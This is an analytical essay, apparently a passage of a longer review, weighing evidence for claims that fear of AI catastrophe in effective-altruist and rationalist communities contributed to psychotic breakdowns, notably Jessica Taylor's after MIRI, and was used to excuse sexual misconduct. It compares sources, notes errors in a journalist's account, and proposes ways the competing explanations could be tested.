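CEA has better data than this but has not published a write-up. Low (2023) explained in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans* that she and a colleague had begun a project in late 2022, prompted by "very sad posts" from women on the EA Forum. They planned to combine the annual EA Survey, conference feedback forms and complaints to CEA. Low was open to finding that things were really bad, or that on the whole they were not. One reader urged her to track down people who had stopped answering the survey or coming to conferences, because the data would otherwise leave out women whose bad experiences had driven them away.

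Low's team said in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects* in May 2023 that it had analysed the existing data and hoped to publish some findings soon. That December, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) invited EAs to take a separate survey on sexual harassment and gender, which CEA's team had requested. In 2026, Young used no results from that survey.

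When a reader asked in November 2025 what had happened to the project, Low replied that the team had finished it. They had interviewed community members (about 40, according to Young), studied research on other communities, written a long internal document and sent recommendations to several EA organisations and groups. She apologised that, "for some bureaucratic reasons", the team had not posted a write-up on the Forum. Six months later Young looked for published results and found none.

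### When the comparison matters

Several people in Young's thread thought the comparison was irrelevant. Many had in mind an account, published three months earlier, of how CEA had handled a sexual harassment case of its own. One commenter wrote that the complaint was about CEA's response, not the number of incidents. The same reasoning applies to Dill. CFAR's panel left the allegations out of its report, which would be no more acceptable if half of American universities did the same.

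An event organiser added that EAs don't set their other standards by the average. They keep encouraging donations even though they already give more than most people. If she found 8% of the people at her events had been harassed, against 10% at other events, she would work on making her events safer rather than on proving they were no worse than usual. But she agreed that a figure of 40% or 0.2% would be important to understand. Another commenter said the only acceptable amount of harassment was none. Young replied that the easiest way to achieve that would be to disband EA.

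The comparison matters more to a woman deciding whether to join. One commenter described a duty to warn women away from EA jobs and events if EA was unusually predatory. If EA was safer than the places where they would otherwise work, the same warning would put them at greater risk. The comparison also matters for choosing a remedy, because a community with far more harassment than universities could probably learn from what universities do, while one with the same rate might have no easy improvements left.

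The answer matters most for Huet's explanation. If misconduct is no more common among people who fear an AI catastrophe than among similar people who don't, the fear probably isn't causing much extra misconduct. The fear could still affect what happens after a woman complains, which none of these rates measure.

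## Did fear of an AI catastrophe cause or excuse the harm?

Huet argues that fear of AI contributed to psychotic breakdowns, and that people used it to excuse the abuse of women. Either claim could be true without the other. For the breakdowns, she relies mostly on one woman's account, which the woman had already published at length. Her evidence that people used the fear as an excuse comes from several interviews and one document.

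### Jessica Taylor's breakdown

Taylor finished a master's degree at Stanford and turned down a better-paid job at Google to do research at MIRI, where she worked from 2015 to 2017. She described what happened to her in two LessWrong posts in 2021, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* in October and *Occupational Infohazards* in December. (An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spreads.)

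Part of her job was to think about AI strategy, including the small chance that someone would build an AI that tortured enormous numbers of people. One way to prevent this was to imagine herself as the person who might build it. She also came to feel that she alone was responsible for solving the problem.

Taylor wrote that the main problem was having these thoughts while being unable, most of the time, to talk about them, not the thoughts themselves. MIRI's leaders thought human-level AI would probably arrive in less than 20 years. MIRI became very secretive and told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion would make it arrive sooner. She had heard for over a year that a blog post could help destroy the world, and she asked whether it was any surprise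 that she came to believe she could destroy everything with subtle movements of her mind.

She left MIRI in June 2017. Three or four months later she took psychedelics, hoping to fix several deep mental problems at once. She then went three nights without sleep and began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her for about a week, but she got worse, and a medication a friend suggested intensified the psychosis. She believed that she was evil and was living in a hell she had made. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, and then had months of severe depression.

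Huet's version is mostly faithful, with some small errors. She mentions the psychedelics and accurately quotes Taylor's remark that her fantasies of being the devil "naturally followed" from her daily surroundings. But she treats the two posts as one and says Taylor spent three weeks in hospital, which is about right only if that includes the halfway house. She also quotes Taylor as "imagining" torture scenarios for her job, while the post's heading uses "thinking about".

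Huet's omissions matter more. She calls Taylor a MIRI employee without mentioning that Taylor had left months before the breakdown, and she leaves out the lost sleep and the secrecy. Leaving out the secrecy weakens Huet's own argument, because MIRI justified the secrecy by the danger of AI. If the secrecy harmed Taylor, then fear of AI harmed her through a workplace policy as well as through frightening thoughts.

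Taylor blamed her job less than a reader of Huet's article might think. She wrote that she was tracing "causality, not blame", and that her work didn't make a breakdown inevitable. In *Occupational Infohazards* she also listed other factors: her friends' conversations, books on evil and spiritual development, and a disturbing chapter about hell in a novel by Scott Alexander. She did not regret choosing MIRI and thought the job had been good for her career.

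### Scott Alexander's explanation

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a different explanation in a comment on Taylor's first post. He attributed the breakdowns to a social circle outside MIRI. He said its members saw ordinary society, MIRI and CFAR as corrupt and traumatising, and tried to free people's minds with difficult conversations and psychedelic drugs. Because the circle recruited among people who knew MIRI and CFAR staff, breakdowns could cluster around the two organisations even if neither had caused them.

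He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this, but many readers found it convincing. Taylor's post had a score above 200 before he commented. By the time she wrote her second post, the first had fallen to 61 and his comment had reached 382.

Taylor replied that before she spent much time talking with the person Alexander thought most responsible, she had already tried psychedelics and felt that people around her were behaving harmfully. Alexander had said that the circle discouraged people from getting psychiatric treatment, but she wrote that her friends in it had decided to send her to a psychiatric hospital. She also pointed to the two former MIRI employees with psychosis, who had not had much contact with the people he blamed. Those two cases are weak evidence against his explanation, because she doesn't describe the employees' work or illnesses, so readers can't tell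 whether MIRI had anything to do with either case.

Alexander later softened his view. He added a note that he and a member of the circle agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 but disagreed about the cause. After looking into it further, he wrote that he disagreed with many of Taylor's interpretations but "generally" agreed with her facts. He now thought the circle's ideas and the psychedelics might have contributed to her problems but were not the only cause. He limited his agreement to the facts about the circle and said he knew nothing about the climate at MIRI, so he did not confirm the part of her story that Huet relied on.

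Taylor's former manager at MIRI did dispute that part. In the LessWrong comments under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, where readers discussed her second post, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". She had written that he told her the pieces needed for human-level AI probably already existed and that she could work out how to put them together. He replied that he hadn't thought this likely and hadn't expected her to produce a workable design.

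Another commenter said that Taylor's problems could have come from outside work. Taylor answered that she had still experienced them at MIRI, and that she had spent most of her post arguing that her work contributed to them. She also admitted that she wanted to stop people from singling out a friend as the cause of her psychosis, and that this had probably made her write more like a lawyer. Both sides relied on memories of conversations that were at least four years old.

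People tend to form delusions out of whatever already occupies them, so the resemblance between Taylor's job and her delusions is weaker evidence than it looks that the job made her psychotic. Her two years at MIRI could explain why she believed she had created hell even if she would have become psychotic anyway. Psychedelics and three nights without sleep might be enough to explain why she became psychotic when she did, although she might not have taken the psychedelics if she had been less distressed.

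MIRI and the circle could also have done harm together. One commenter suggested that many people in the community thought of themselves as good because they worked on AI safety or EA. If someone persuaded them this work was a sham, they might conclude they were evil, which several people reported believing during their breakdowns. If this is right, the people who broke down should have been more devoted to the cause than those who heard the same criticisms and stayed well, but nobody seems to have checked whether they were.

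Huet adds that several people in Taylor's circle had similar episodes, but she doesn't show that fear of AI contributed to either of the two suicides she mentions. Taylor cautioned that some of the cases she knew of were hard to attribute to MIRI or CFAR because the people had never worked at either.

A better test would compare rates of psychosis among MIRI's researchers, its other staff, and people in the circle who had never worked there. But MIRI was so small that one or two cases could change the result.

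### The same fear in other people

Qiaochu Yuan described how the fear changed him, though he did not describe a breakdown. He began spending time with rationalists in 2013. He left his PhD, stopped planning for retirement, and drifted away from old friends who weren't devoting all their time to preventing an AI catastrophe. He told Huet that this frame of mind "really distorts your ability to care about anything else".

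Giving up on a pension makes sense for someone who expects the world to end before he retires. Losing touch with friends outside the community is more worrying, because they might notice if his beliefs or behaviour were becoming strange.

The fear can also help someone. Brennan interviewed Mike Blume, who joined a rationalist group house when he was depressed and unemployed. In the mornings he would tell himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He did learn, and his mood improved, though he thought nobody could live like this forever. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

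Brennan thinks that how well a rationalist group does depends largely on its activities. Groups usually did well if they were building something or learning practical skills, but did badly if they spent their time analysing one another. One such group had tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades.

Fear of AI encouraged some of these conversations. People who thought their depression or procrastination was stopping them from preventing human extinction would try almost anything to fix it. One interviewee, who knew a violent breakaway group, said that a story in which every action has great meaning is "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person". Taylor's delusions closely resembled this obsession.

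Most of Brennan's interviewees said that the core problem in their groups was what people believed, even if isolation and manipulation made it worse. This supports Huet's general view that ideas can do serious damage. But the most harmful beliefs they described were not mainly about AI. Leverage Research, which Taylor compared with MIRI, developed a psychological theory that eventually led some of its researchers to believe in demons. Dill taught members of his camp that everyone is secretly selfish. The breakaway group, which Brennan links to six violent deaths, believed in always escalating when threatened.

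The journalist Max Read, writing about the same breakaway group, called rationalism "a breeding ground" for cult-like groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Many people in the healthier groups also feared AI, so the fear alone can't be enough to make a group go wrong. It may have made things worse in groups that already had other problems.

Taylor told Brennan that rationalists' distrust of mainstream experts can lead them to try to work everything out for themselves, which some can't do well. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said. This explanation is broader than fear of AI, although she gave the development of self-improving AI as an example of what makes rationalists distrust society.

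### Fear as an excuse for abuse

Huet wrote that "opportunists" used the prospect of doom to excuse abuse, but opportunists will use whatever excuse works. If an abuser's friends had already decided to protect him, they might have cited AI risk only because people around them took it seriously. Without that fear, they would have found another excuse, and the woman he abused might have been no better off. The fear did more harm if it dissuaded people who would otherwise have helped her.

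Only Joseph and the anonymous woman recalled people mentioning AI when playing down misconduct or complaints about it. Huet paraphrases the remarks in both accounts, so readers don't know the exact words. Joseph's peers were responding to stories about other people, and some may simply not have believed the stories. The anonymous woman's account is stronger evidence because people were telling her that her own complaint would harm the cause.

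The passages Huet quotes from the CFAR panel's summary don't mention AI. The panel called Dill "an important community hub and driver" and praised him as aligned with CFAR's goals, which included reducing the risk from AI, so it may have had that risk in mind. But a church or a political campaign could praise a popular volunteer in similar terms. The quoted passages don't show that fear of AI was why his usefulness counted in his favour.

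Dill's followers made a similar calculation that didn't involve AI when they made sacrifices for the sake of his supposed genius. Such reasoning is a form of consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought consequentialism was one of the riskier ideas for rationalists to take seriously. One said that "something, something dead babies" can justify an awful lot. People can use any sufficiently large benefit to justify their actions, though few sound larger than preventing human extinction.

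The calculation is also a bad one for anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that predatory people harm a research community however clever they are, and that their behaviour is strong evidence that they don't care enough about doing good. Abuse can also drive capable women out of AI safety. Fear of AI is therefore a good reason to act on complaints. Anyone who stayed silent because of that fear may have weighed the loss of an accused man's research without considering the loss of the women's.

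### Explanations that don't need AI

Many of the women's experiences have more ordinary explanations. Because work, housing and dating overlapped, a woman who complained could lose her friends and home as well as her job. Leverage was an extreme case. Brennan reports that many of its researchers relied on it for housing, meals, therapy and friendship, and that some felt helpless after they left. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people can experience the same group very differently, depending partly on whether they feel secure enough to object or leave.

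A few people also controlled many of the jobs and grants. No organisation had authority over the whole scene, so a ban by CEA or CFAR covered only its own events. The ordinary wish to protect a colleague may have mattered too. Shen's mediator, for example, made a remark about the man's career.

A commenter on the EA Forum saw similar patterns in Hollywood and the arts, and recommended the book *Citadels of Pride*. In both Hollywood and the Bay Area, work and private life overlapped, powerful men controlled the money, people who spoke up suffered for it, and there was no good way to report abuse. Women in Hollywood were silenced without any fear of AI, so retaliation and silence in the Bay Area are not in themselves evidence for Huet's explanation. The fear could still have made matters worse there.

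The fear may also have helped to create these conditions. A woman who thinks that only AI safety matters has few possible employers, and if she has drifted away from old friends, as Yuan did, she has fewer people to turn to. She might then stay silent even if nobody told her that her complaint would endanger humanity. This explanation would fit accounts like Shen's, in which AI never came up, better than the idea that people openly used AI as an excuse.

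One way to test these explanations is to compare AI safety organisations with EA organisations that work on global poverty or animal welfare, some of which also have few funders and a close social scene. If AI safety organisations handled similar complaints worse, that would support Huet. If both handled them equally badly, the shared conditions would be the more likely cause.

If fear of AI makes people lenient, we would expect them to be more lenient towards accused men who do AI safety research than towards equally popular accused men who do other work. Dill's case suggests that a man didn't need to be a researcher to be treated leniently.

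The most direct evidence would be private messages between the people who decided what to do about a complaint, especially messages they wrote before it became public. The anonymous woman's withdrawn job offers would be a good case to check. If an employer wrote to a colleague that hiring her would harm AI safety, this would be much better evidence for Huet's explanation than anyone's memory of a conversation. If the employer wrote only about legal risk or friendship with the accused man, this would support a more ordinary explanation.
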